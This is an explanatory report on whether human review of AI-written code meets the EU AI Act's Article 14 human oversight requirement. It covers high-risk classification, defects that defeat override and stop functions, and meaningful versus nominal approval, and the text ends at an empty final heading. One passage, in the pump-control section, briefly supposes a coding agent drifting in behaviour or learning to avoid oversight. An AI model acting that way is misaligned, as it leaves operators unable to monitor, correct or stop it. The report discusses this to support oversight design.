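# Human Review of AI-Generated Code and the Human Oversight Requirement of EU AI Act Article 14

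## AI-generated code, code review and the EU AI Act

In code review, a person examines a proposed software change and can reject it before it goes into the product. The practice developed when people wrote the code. It caught mistakes and meant that at least one engineer besides the author understood the change. At some large companies, AI systems now write most of the new code, and a person may read all, some or none of it.

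Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article does not mention source code or code review, so it does not settle how much code a person has to read. A company could read every line of a system's code and still give users no way to stop the system. It could also ship unread code in a system with a working stop button.

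### From prompt to release

A developer at a company that sells credit-scoring software to banks might ask a coding agent to make the software treat applicants with a short credit history differently. Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Devin, are AI systems that plan, write, test and change software with little step-by-step direction. According to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), an agent given this kind of request breaks it into subtasks, writes code across several files, writes tests, debugs whatever fails and prepares the result for deployment.

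The agent then submits its work as a change, usually a pull request, which shows the lines to be added and removed along with a short description. Automated checks typically build the software, run the tests and scan for known security flaws. Next, a person usually reads the change and approves it, sends it back or rejects it. Approval allows the change to be merged into the shared codebase. Release to customers may follow weeks later, or within minutes if the company has automated releases.

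If a coding agent misreads a request, it may well write tests that match its misreading, and every check will pass. Someone who knows what the developer wanted therefore has to compare the change with the request.

A reviewer makes that comparison first. In the credit example, the reviewer would check whether the new rule affects only the applicants it is meant for, and what happens when the credit history field is empty. The reviewer then looks for changes nobody asked for, such as a disabled log entry, a break in the button loan officers use to override a score, code that sends applicants' data somewhere new, or an outside software package unfamiliar to the team. A reviewer also checks whether the tests would fail if the rule were wrong, and whether another engineer could maintain the code next year. Much of this depends on knowledge that isn't in the change itself, such as what the company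 has promised its banks.

Kang recalls that the autocomplete tools of 2021 to 2023 suggested a line or a function at a time, and the programmer had to accept each suggestion. This made human attention hard to skip, however brief it was. With an agent, the first natural point for a person to look at the code is when the change is finished, so skipping review then means that no person has looked at it.

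Some companies may remove that moment on purpose, by letting an agent merge its own work once the checks pass. Kang proposes a controlled version of this for banks and other regulated firms, with three tiers of oversight:

- For strategic functions such as credit approval, a person approves the approach before the agent writes anything, and authorises deployment at the end.
- For most work that touches customers, the agent writes and tests alone, and a person approves deployment.
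- For low-impact internal work, no person approves anything. The pipeline deploys the change, and monitoring afterwards calls in a person if something looks wrong.

Under Kang's scheme, a new credit approval threshold belongs in the first tier and an extra field in an internal log belongs in the last. The argument for the last tier is that if people review everything at the old speed, the review uses up the time that the agent saved. The scheme depends on sorting tasks correctly, and Kang concedes that confidently held but wrong information about a task can put it in the wrong tier. Kang's evidence consists of a productivity model and comparisons with regulatory texts, so it does not show how often tasks would be mis-sorted in a working bank.

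Human review can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. An urgent fix may skip review, or the reviewer may rely on a second AI system to read the code, or skim a change that runs to thousands of lines. In the last two cases, the pull request still shows a human approval.

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

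Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a higher figure in June 2026. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark from the company's Anthropic Institute, states that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure measures code, not engineers, as the website The State of AI points out in response to a widely shared post that misreported it as 80% of engineers having "moved to agents".

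Both companies sell AI coding tools, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers and probably use AI for coding much more than the typical firm does. Both figures measure who wrote the code. They don't show how closely anyone read it, since a reviewer could have "approved" it after an hour's study or a glance.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, by the company's count, Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2024. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) reports that they still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, so each of them presumably has far more code to read. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, according to a passage of the report reproduced on the link blog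 skybrian. The company estimated that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. By that estimate, it would have missed about two thirds of them, though the checks in place at the time had missed them all.

### What the AI Act covers, and whom

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: a short list of banned practices, high-risk systems, limited-risk systems with transparency duties, and all other systems, which the Act leaves mostly unregulated. The detailed engineering requirements in Articles 8 to 15 apply to high-risk systems and include risk management, technical documentation, logging, cybersecurity and human oversight.

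Article 14's oversight requirement can apply to software only if the software is an AI system. The Act's definition, which *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European standards body CEN repeats almost word for word, covers a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition concerns what software does when it runs and has no clause about who or what wrote the code. On a plain reading, then, using an agent to write a payroll program of fixed rules does not make the program an AI system. A credit-scoring model that learned from past loans is an AI system even if people wrote all its code.

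An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product safety law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's example is an AI application in robot-assisted surgery. The second applies when the system has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding whether a person can get a loan. The credit-scoring system from the example above would normally be high-risk under Annex III.

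The Act divides duties between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that commissioned its own scoring system and ran it under its own name would be both provider and deployer.

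The provider reviews the code, usually before the deployer has seen anything, while oversight in use falls largely to the deployer, with tools and instructions that the provider has to supply. The maker of the coding agent does not become the provider or deployer of the scoring system merely because its tool wrote the code. This is an inference from the definitions, but it agrees with Kang's description of financial supervision, where an institution is responsible for the code it runs whether a person or an agent wrote it.

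A change made after release can also matter legally. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A coding agent can produce such a change as easily as a trivial one, and a pull request does not automatically flag it as substantial.

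### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", dated 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them. For Annex III systems, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out. For AI in Annex I products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

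The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026. A company that ships AI-generated code today may therefore have duties under the Act, but the human oversight requirement does not apply yet.

For Annex I products, even the content of the duties is unsettled. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists further legislation that the Commission must adopt to specify which of these systems are covered, which of the Act's requirements the Commission may limit for them, and under what conditions. It also lists guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, which the Commission had not yet issued as of July 2026.

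### The state of the standards

Articles 8 to 15 are worded broadly, and an engineer could read "effectively overseen" in many ways. The EU usually makes such phrases concrete through harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that does not follow one has to show that its system meets those requirements.

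The standards for high-risk AI are late. The Commission requested them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. They missed both deadlines, and the delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026).

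One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October. Some accounts give October as the publication date because the standard had no legal effect under the Act until that citation. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with the human oversight requirement. It still has some relevance to code review because it covers how an organisation develops and maintains its AI systems, which is when code review takes place.

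The human oversight standard is unfinished, and its number has changed. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, referred readers to the draft prEN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafting committee has since split that draft into three parts. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists them as of July 2026: prEN 18229-1 now covers only logging, prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, and prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the German standards body published prEN 18229-3 as a draft in August and took public comments until 7 October.

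The logging part is due to be published on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If the human oversight part were published on the same day as the logging part and cited as quickly, providers of Annex III systems would have only roughly three months with a usable standard before the rules start. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

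Since the high-risk rules do not yet apply, no authority has enforced Article 14 and no court has decided a case under it. Claims about what regulators expect therefore rest on the text of the Act and on non-binding guidance. AESIA presents its guideline as practical recommendations until the standards are available, and wrote the December 2025 version before the Digital Omnibus became law. The Commission's website notes that the short summaries above each article have no legal force. A provider may have good reasons to make a person read AI-written code before release, but whether the Act ever requires this is a matter of interpretation.

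## What Article 14 requires and when it reaches AI-generated code

Suppose a company sells CV-screening software to employers. The software reads each job application, compares it with the job description, gives the applicant a score and shows a recruiter the ranked list. A coding agent wrote three parts of it:

- the ranking function, which calculates the scores and puts the applicants in order
- the logging function, which records each ranking and every later change to it
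- the override function, which lets a recruiter move an applicant up or down the list, or set the ranking aside

The company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. Before release, the provider's engineers may have read all of the agent's code, some of it or none.

The CV-screening software is a high-risk AI system. Annex III covers AI that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a ranking tool of almost exactly this kind as an example. The recruiters in that example can review and override the rankings, but the Commission still classes the tool as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Article 14 will therefore apply to the software once the rules for Annex III systems start.

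### What people must be able to do while the system is in use

Article 14(1) requires the system's designers and developers to build it, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The CV-screening software meets this requirement only if a recruiter who opens a list of 300 ranked applicants can effectively oversee it.

Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The main risk here is discrimination. For example, the ranking function might mark applicants down for career breaks, which would disadvantage many women. The paragraph covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the provider also has to consider a recruiter who rejects everyone below rank 50 without opening their applications. Oversight supplements careful engineering,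 and it matters in particular for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", such as those on data quality and testing.

Article 14(3) requires the oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Software that sends rejection letters by itself needs stronger measures than software that only sorts a list. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as the override function, or identify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having recruiters open a random sample of low-ranked applications every week. The provider has to identify the deployer's measures before the product goes on the market, and Article 13 requires it to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*.

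Article 14(4) then lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** A recruiter should know, for instance, that the software handles foreign qualifications poorly, and should be able to notice if applicants from one university suddenly vanish from the top of the list.
- **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system.
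- **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 82 might be an estimated probability of success in the job or merely a position relative to the other applicants.
- **Disregard, override or reverse an output**, or decide not to use the system at all in a particular case.
- **Intervene or stop the system**, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. For the CV-screening software, that would include sending no rejection letters on the basis of a half-finished ranking.

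Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which does not concern CV screening.

A recruiter can have all five abilities without ever seeing the source code, and most recruiters could not read it anyway.

The provider cannot ensure that a competent recruiter uses the system, however, so Article 26 gives that job to the deployer, here the employer. The employer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) summarises as "assigning competent human oversight". If a junior recruiter can click the override button but has to justify every click to a manager who dislikes delays, the employer has arguably not given the recruiter the authority to use it. The employer also cannot make up for a missing override button by assigning excellent recruiters, because the provider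 has to build the button.

### "We review our AI-generated code, so we satisfy Article 14"

The provider of the CV-screening software might reason as follows:

1. Our engineers read every change the coding agent makes, and they can reject it.
2. Reading a change with the power to reject it is human oversight.
3. Article 14 requires human oversight.
4. Therefore, we satisfy Article 14.

Premise 1 is a factual claim that may be true. Premise 2 is true in the everyday sense of "oversight", since the engineers do oversee the coding agent. Premise 3 is true only in the Act's sense, which means overseeing the high-risk AI system while it is in use. Because "human oversight" means different things in premises 2 and 3, the conclusion doesn't follow.

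| | Code review | Oversight under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What a person examines | A proposed change to the software | The operation and output of the finished system |
| When | Before merge or release | While the system is in use |
| Who does it | Usually the provider's engineers | People whom the deployer assigns, such as recruiters |
| What they can do | Reject the change or send it back | Disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system |

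Article 14(1) requires that a system be "designed and developed" so that people can oversee it, but it does not require any particular development activity. The provider could reply that code review is part of development, which is correct, but even a thorough review of a product with no override function would only confirm that the function is missing.

Another reply is that Article 14(3) allows measures the provider takes before the product goes on the market, and code review may be one of them. But Article 14(3) refers to measures that the provider builds into the system or that the deployer can implement, and under Article 14(4) the system must reach the deployer in a form that lets overseers do their work. Code review leaves nothing in the product for a recruiter to use.

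For the same reason, shipping unread code does not in itself breach Article 14. If recruiters have the five abilities in practice, the system satisfies the article's text whether or not an engineer read the code. This is an inference from the wording, and other articles of the Act may still make unread code a problem.

### When a defect in the code defeats oversight

The best argument for a connection between Article 14 and AI-generated code starts with the software a recruiter uses to oversee the system. In the CV-screening product, the coding agent wrote much of the code for the override button, the log and the on-screen explanation.

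Suppose a recruiter moves an applicant from rank 212 to rank 10. The override function saves the new position, and the screen confirms it. But every night the ranking function recalculates the whole list and overwrites the saved positions, so by morning the applicant is back at 212. The recruiter has moved on to arranging interviews and never finds out. The agent wrote the two functions in separate tasks, and each passes its own tests.

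In this case the provider built an override function and described it in the instructions, but recruiters still cannot override the system. Similar defects can remove the other abilities:

- The log attributes the overnight recalculation to the recruiter, so nobody monitoring the system can see that the software is undoing human decisions.
- The display shows the reasons for last week's score next to this week's, so the recruiter misinterprets the ranking.
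- The stop button halts new rankings, but a queue of automatic rejection letters keeps running, so the system has not stopped in a safe state.

Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and a button whose effect does not last fails that standard on any natural reading. An engineer who had read both functions together would probably have asked which one takes precedence when they conflict. Code review can therefore help a provider satisfy Article 14, although it is not itself the oversight that the article requires.

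How much testing helps depends on the defect. A tester could catch the nightly overwrite without reading any code by overriding a ranking, waiting a day and looking again. A reviewer who saw only the override function would have missed it. Testing is much weaker against faults that appear under rare conditions, such as two recruiters editing the same list in the same second. A careful reader of the code has a better chance of finding those. Article 14 does not specify which method a provider should use to check whether its controls work.

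Article 8 could extend this argument, because it requires providers to comply with the high-risk requirements taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If competent engineers generally agreed that a person should read the code behind a stop button, a provider that skipped this step might find it hard to show that its stop button was reliable. This inference is fairly speculative while engineering practice is changing so quickly.

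Even in its strongest form, the argument covers only the functions through which people oversee the system and any other code that can interfere with those functions, such as the nightly recalculation. A fault in the page where employers pay their invoices is irrelevant to Article 14 unless it can affect the rankings or the controls.

### The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems

Article 14's requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission published its draft guidelines for classifying these systems on 19 May 2026, in separate parts on general principles, Annex I products and Annex III uses. The original deadline was 2 February, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026).

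The European Commission does not appear to have published a final version of its high-risk classification guidelines as of early December 2026. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page describes them as a draft awaiting formal adoption, with a consultation open until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) states that there is no formal timetable.

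The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover only which systems are high-risk. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the obligations of those systems' providers and deployers, so the draft gives little help with the meaning of "effectively overseen".

For Annex III systems, the European Commission writes that "the only relevant determinant" of high-risk status is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement does not change that purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". If a recruiter's power to override a ranking does not change the classification, an engineer's approval of the ranking code presumably doesn't either.

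Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because it can help show that a system has little influence on decisions. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems with a listed use on this ground, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. In the Commission's examples, a tool that organises CVs into a searchable database qualifies, but one that ranks applicants does not. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, and the CV-screening software almost certainly does this.

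The draft also covers products with many possible uses, which include most coding agents. A system's intended purpose depends on how the provider describes it in instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation. If these materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion of the scope" of the high-risk requirements and names agentic systems among the products it could affect.

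A customer can also bring a general-purpose tool into the high-risk category. Data Protection Report gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs and so takes on the duties of a provider. Which system is high-risk depends on what the customer asks the agent to do. If an employer tells a coding agent to read 300 CVs and rank them, the agent itself is the AI system with the high-risk use. If the employer tells it to write a program that ranks CVs, the high-risk system is normally the program, if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

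### A coding tool used for ordinary software

The simplest case is a developer using a coding agent to build, for example, a hotel booking website. The agent is probably an AI system under the Act. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes agents as able to take in information from their environment and act in ways that may affect it. The law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission considers agents fully covered by the Act, even though the Act does not define them.

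An AI system can be covered by the Act without being high-risk. Annex III lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive. Writing software is not on it. Article 14 therefore does not apply to the agent unless the agent has another purpose that is on the list, and it does not apply to the booking website either. Article 14 does not require the developer to read the agent's code, though the developer may have other good reasons to do so, and other laws on privacy or product liability may matter.

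AI used for a non-sensitive task is generally not high-risk, even when the customer works in a sensitive sector. For digital infrastructure such as cloud services and data centres, the Commission places AI for managing trouble tickets or optimising a network outside the high-risk category, because neither performs a direct safety function. A coding agent that improves a cloud company's billing pages is even further from performing such a function.

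### A coding tool used to build a high-risk system

The CV-screening software is high-risk, so its provider must meet Article 14, but the coding agent that helped build it is normally an ordinary tool.

The draft guidelines leave some doubt about whether the agent is part of the high-risk system. Where several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission would treat the combination as one system. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Components fall outside if they are genuinely separable, go into service independently and do not contribute to that purpose. The combination more plausibly consists only of the systems that work together when the product is in use. If an agent that wrote the ranking function also counted as contributing to every ranking, any AI tool that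 helped to build a high-risk product would itself become high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of Annex III as a limited and targeted list.

The answer could change if the agent stays connected after release. For example, it might read recruiters' feedback every night and rewrite the ranking function in response. It would then help determine which applicants a recruiter sees first, and the provider would struggle to describe it as separable from the ranking software. Article 14 would probably cover the two as a single system, and people would need a way to monitor and stop the nightly rewriting as well as the rankings.

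For the ordinary case, in which the agent's work ends before release, four other articles have more to do with code review than Article 14 does:

- Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible through design and development, and test the system before release.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, which the provider has to keep up to date as the software changes.
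- Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, secure and "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including faults within the system itself.
- Article 17 requires a quality management system, with procedures for controlling and checking design and development.

None of them mentions code review. Article 15 perhaps comes closest, because it requires "technical and organisational measures" against faults, as the text in Eduverse shows. Having an engineer read the ranking function is an organisational measure against faults in it, and so is having a separate team test it. A provider that wants its code review to serve a legal purpose therefore has a stronger case under Article 15 than under Article 14.

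These duties fall on the provider, but an employer can take them on unintentionally. If an employer has its own coding agent rewrite the ranking function of the software it bought, that may be a substantial modification, which would make the employer subject to a provider's obligations under Article 25. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens.

### A coding agent that is itself high-risk

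In a few cases the coding agent may itself be the high-risk system. None of the Commission's examples on critical infrastructure or employment involves a coding agent, so the analysis of the two cases below is inferred from the Commission's general tests.

#### An agent that changes control software while it runs

A water company might let an agent modify the software that controls its pumps while the pumps are running. Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the water supply. Under the draft guidelines, the agent would fall into this category only if a member state has identified the company as a critical entity under a separate EU directive and the agent directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against harm to people or property.

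Whether the agent meets the protection condition depends on what the company uses it for:

- If the agent rewrites the pump software to save electricity, it is probably not high-risk, because the European Commission excludes systems that merely optimise cost or efficiency.
- If it watches for dangerous pressure and changes the pump limits to prevent a burst main, it probably is high-risk, because preventing or limiting physical damage is a safety function.
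- If it only closes security holes, it is probably not high-risk, because recital 55 of the Act separates cybersecurity components from safety components. This would hold even though a bad patch could stop the pumps.

General maintenance is the hardest variant to classify. The agent fixes bugs across the control software, including the code that keeps pressure within safe limits. It does not perform a protective function itself, but one bad change could disable the code that does. The Commission's test is based primarily on the protective function that the AI system performs, which suggests that the agent is not high-risk. The category's stated aim supports the opposite conclusion, since recital 55 refers to failures that could endanger life and health on a large scale.

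The draft's wording suggests that the maintenance agent is not high-risk unless its provider intends it to perform a safety function. This is odd, because the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include an AI-based pressure sensor in the water network, yet an agent that could switch off the sensor's alarm would not be high-risk. An independent backup would make this less worrying, and the Commission tells providers to consider whether one exists when they classify a system.

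The draft's electricity examples add to the uncertainty. The Commission classes AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions as high-risk. It excludes another anomaly detector because a human operator checks its findings and it has no direct safety function. The two systems differ little, and the second example is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that human involvement does not affect classification.

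If the agent is high-risk, code review and Article 14 oversight largely overlap. Article 14(4) lists the abilities to disregard and to reverse the output of a high-risk system. The agent's output is code, so an operator who reads a proposed change to the pump software and rejects it is disregarding the output of a system in use, and an operator who restores the previous version is reversing it.

The operator has to be able to stop the agent as well as read its changes. Stopping it halfway through an update could leave one pump on the new software and the pump next to it on the old, so a "safe state" might mean returning both to the last version known to work. Article 14 does not say that a person must approve every change in advance. Waiting for approval could be dangerous when an agent has to react to rising pressure within seconds. The provider might instead rely on fixed limits that the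 agent cannot alter, with an alarm and a fast way to undo changes.

An agent may also change its behaviour over time or learn to avoid oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses both problems and concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". This conclusion depends largely on the drift being untraceable. An agent that changes pump software only through recorded, reversible edits is far easier to trace than one that also rewrites its own instructions. The paper recommends that providers start by making an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. For the water company, this would show which pumps the agent can reach and whether it can alter the alarms.

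#### A tool that allocates or evaluates developers' work

Annex III covers AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A software company might use such AI to assign tasks to developers or score their performance.

Whether a task-allocation tool falls in the high-risk category depends on the criteria it uses. Assigning work by availability or required certification doesn't put a tool in that category, but giving the most interesting projects to developers who finish quickly and respond fast to messages does. The European Commission gives a similar example of a law firm whose AI distributes client matters based on lawyers' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails. It classes that system as high-risk because the allocation affects both the lawyers' current working conditions and their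 long-term careers.

Whether a tool evaluates workers depends partly on who sees its results and what they are for. In the Commission's view, a tool that supports workers in their tasks is not high-risk if it does not push them to be more productive and flags possible problems only to the worker. An AI reviewer that privately warns a developer about a bug fits this description. If the tool also has a dashboard on which managers compare developers by their bug rates, it is evaluating performance.

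Many AI code reviewers fall between these two cases. They post their comments on the pull request, where colleagues and managers can read them, so the comments do not go "only" to the worker. This alone probably doesn't make the reviewer high-risk, because its purpose is still to check the code. The Commission reasons similarly about a courier company's parcel-tracking system, where any monitoring of employees is incidental, provided the company does not also intend the system for performance assessment. A software company that later used the AI reviewer's comments in annual appraisals could no longer rely on this reasoning, and it might become the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the tool's intended purpose.

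Oversight of such a tool concerns decisions about people. A team lead must be able to understand a developer's score, notice when it looks wrong and disregard it. Reading the developer's code may help the team lead judge whether the score is fair, but approving the code for release does not correct an unfair score.

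## Meaningful review and nominal approval

Suppose the provider of the CV-screening software tells its coding agent to fix the nightly recalculation so that it no longer overwrites a recruiter's changes to the ranking. The agent submits a 600-line change. A careful engineer traces what happens to a saved ranking position overnight, notices that the fix fails whenever a new application arrives, and sends the change back. A hurried engineer sees that the tests pass and approves it.

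After the agent corrects its mistake and the careful engineer approves the new version, the pull request shows a human approval, just as the hurried engineer's does. But the hurried engineer gave a nominal approval, which is a recorded sign-off without an examination that could have changed the outcome.

### Conditions for a meaningful review

The AI Act does not define meaningful code review. The six conditions below are inferred from data protection law, research on human oversight and ordinary engineering practice. A review can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

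- **Competence.** The reviewer understands the code and what it is for. An engineer who is new to the product may not know that a nightly job exists.
- **Information.** The reviewer can see the original request, the surrounding code and the test results. An expert who sees only the override function can't tell that the ranking function will overwrite its work.
- **Time.** Nobody can trace 600 lines in a five-minute gap.
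- **Authority to refuse.** The reviewer can reject the change without asking permission or paying for it later. A manager who overrules every rejection before a deadline takes this authority away.
- **Independence from the author.** The reviewer does not simply share the assumptions that produced the code.
- **A real chance of changing the outcome.** The change waits for the reviewer's answer. If the pipeline merges it after 24 hours regardless, a slow reviewer has no say.

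Competence, information and time come in degrees, and a reviewer with half the time needed will still find some defects. A lack of independence also weakens a review without making it worthless. Authority and a real chance of changing the outcome are closer to all-or-nothing. An expert who reads the code for hours cannot stop a defect if the release goes ahead whatever the reviewer writes.

A review is meaningful if the engineer would have noticed and stopped a serious defect, even if there was none to find. This is hard to tell from a list of approvals, because an engineer may approve fifty changes in a row simply because all fifty were fine.

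### The analogy with data protection law

Lawyers had already encountered nominal approval in data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank whose software rejects loan applications might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every rejection.

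The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, stated in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

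Competence, authority, information and actual influence on the result come from these guidelines. The guidelines also imply a need for time, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in two seconds. Independence comes from software engineering, where a second person reads the code because authors tend to see what they meant to write.

The EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond who formally made the decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores predicting whether people would repay their debts, and lenders then decided whom to lend to. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment does not list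 what a bank employee must do for human involvement to count, so the Working Party's guidelines are more useful for code review.

Article 22 of the GDPR is only an analogy here because merging a code change is not a decision about a particular person. Article 22 may well apply to the rejection of a job applicant, but whether human involvement was meaningful would then depend on what the recruiter did, since an engineer who reviewed the ranking code six months earlier never considered that applicant.

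Human involvement also has a different legal effect under the two laws. Under the GDPR, it can take a decision outside Article 22, but under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules merely by adding a human. A provider can use the Working Party's test as good practice, but it can't cite the GDPR as the source of a duty to review code.

### AESIA's forced errors

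AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 14 is about people who oversee a finished AI system, such as a doctor who checks the insulin doses a pump proposes. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a human "on the loop", who checks actions afterwards and can reverse them. AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. This goes further than Article 14, which does not require advance approval.

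The guide also recommends training that ends with an assessment, with special attention to the arrival of new versions of the system. It recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did.

AESIA's most useful idea for code review is the "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. In AESIA's example, a pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it for testing before release and for training staff. AESIA presents it as optional and restricts it to test environments, since an error planted in a live system could lead to a real mistake.

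A software company could adapt the idea as follows:

1. Copy the codebase into a test environment that cannot release anything to customers.
2. Take real changes by the coding agent and plant defects in some of them. One might be an override that doesn't survive the night, another a log entry that names the wrong user, and a third a test that passes whatever the code does.
3. Mix these with clean changes and give them to the usual reviewers, with the usual tools and deadlines. The reviewers know that such exercises take place, but not which changes contain a defect.
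4. Count the defects they catch and the clean changes they wrongly reject.

Without clean changes in the exercise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Small exercises also measure individual performance imprecisely. If someone catches six of ten planted defects, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so the exercise is better suited to testing a team's review process than to ranking its members.

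Planted defects can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted defects, their detection rate is 60%. If they find 12 real defects in the same code, the estimated total is 12 / 0.6 = 20, which leaves eight undiscovered. This assumes that planted defects are as hard to find as real ones. But people tend to plant fairly obvious mistakes, and reviewers are probably more alert when they know about the exercise, so the estimate is likely to be too low.

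No authority has asked providers to test code reviewers this way. Such testing is good practice at most, though it directly measures whether reviewers stop defects.

### How developers check the work of coding agents

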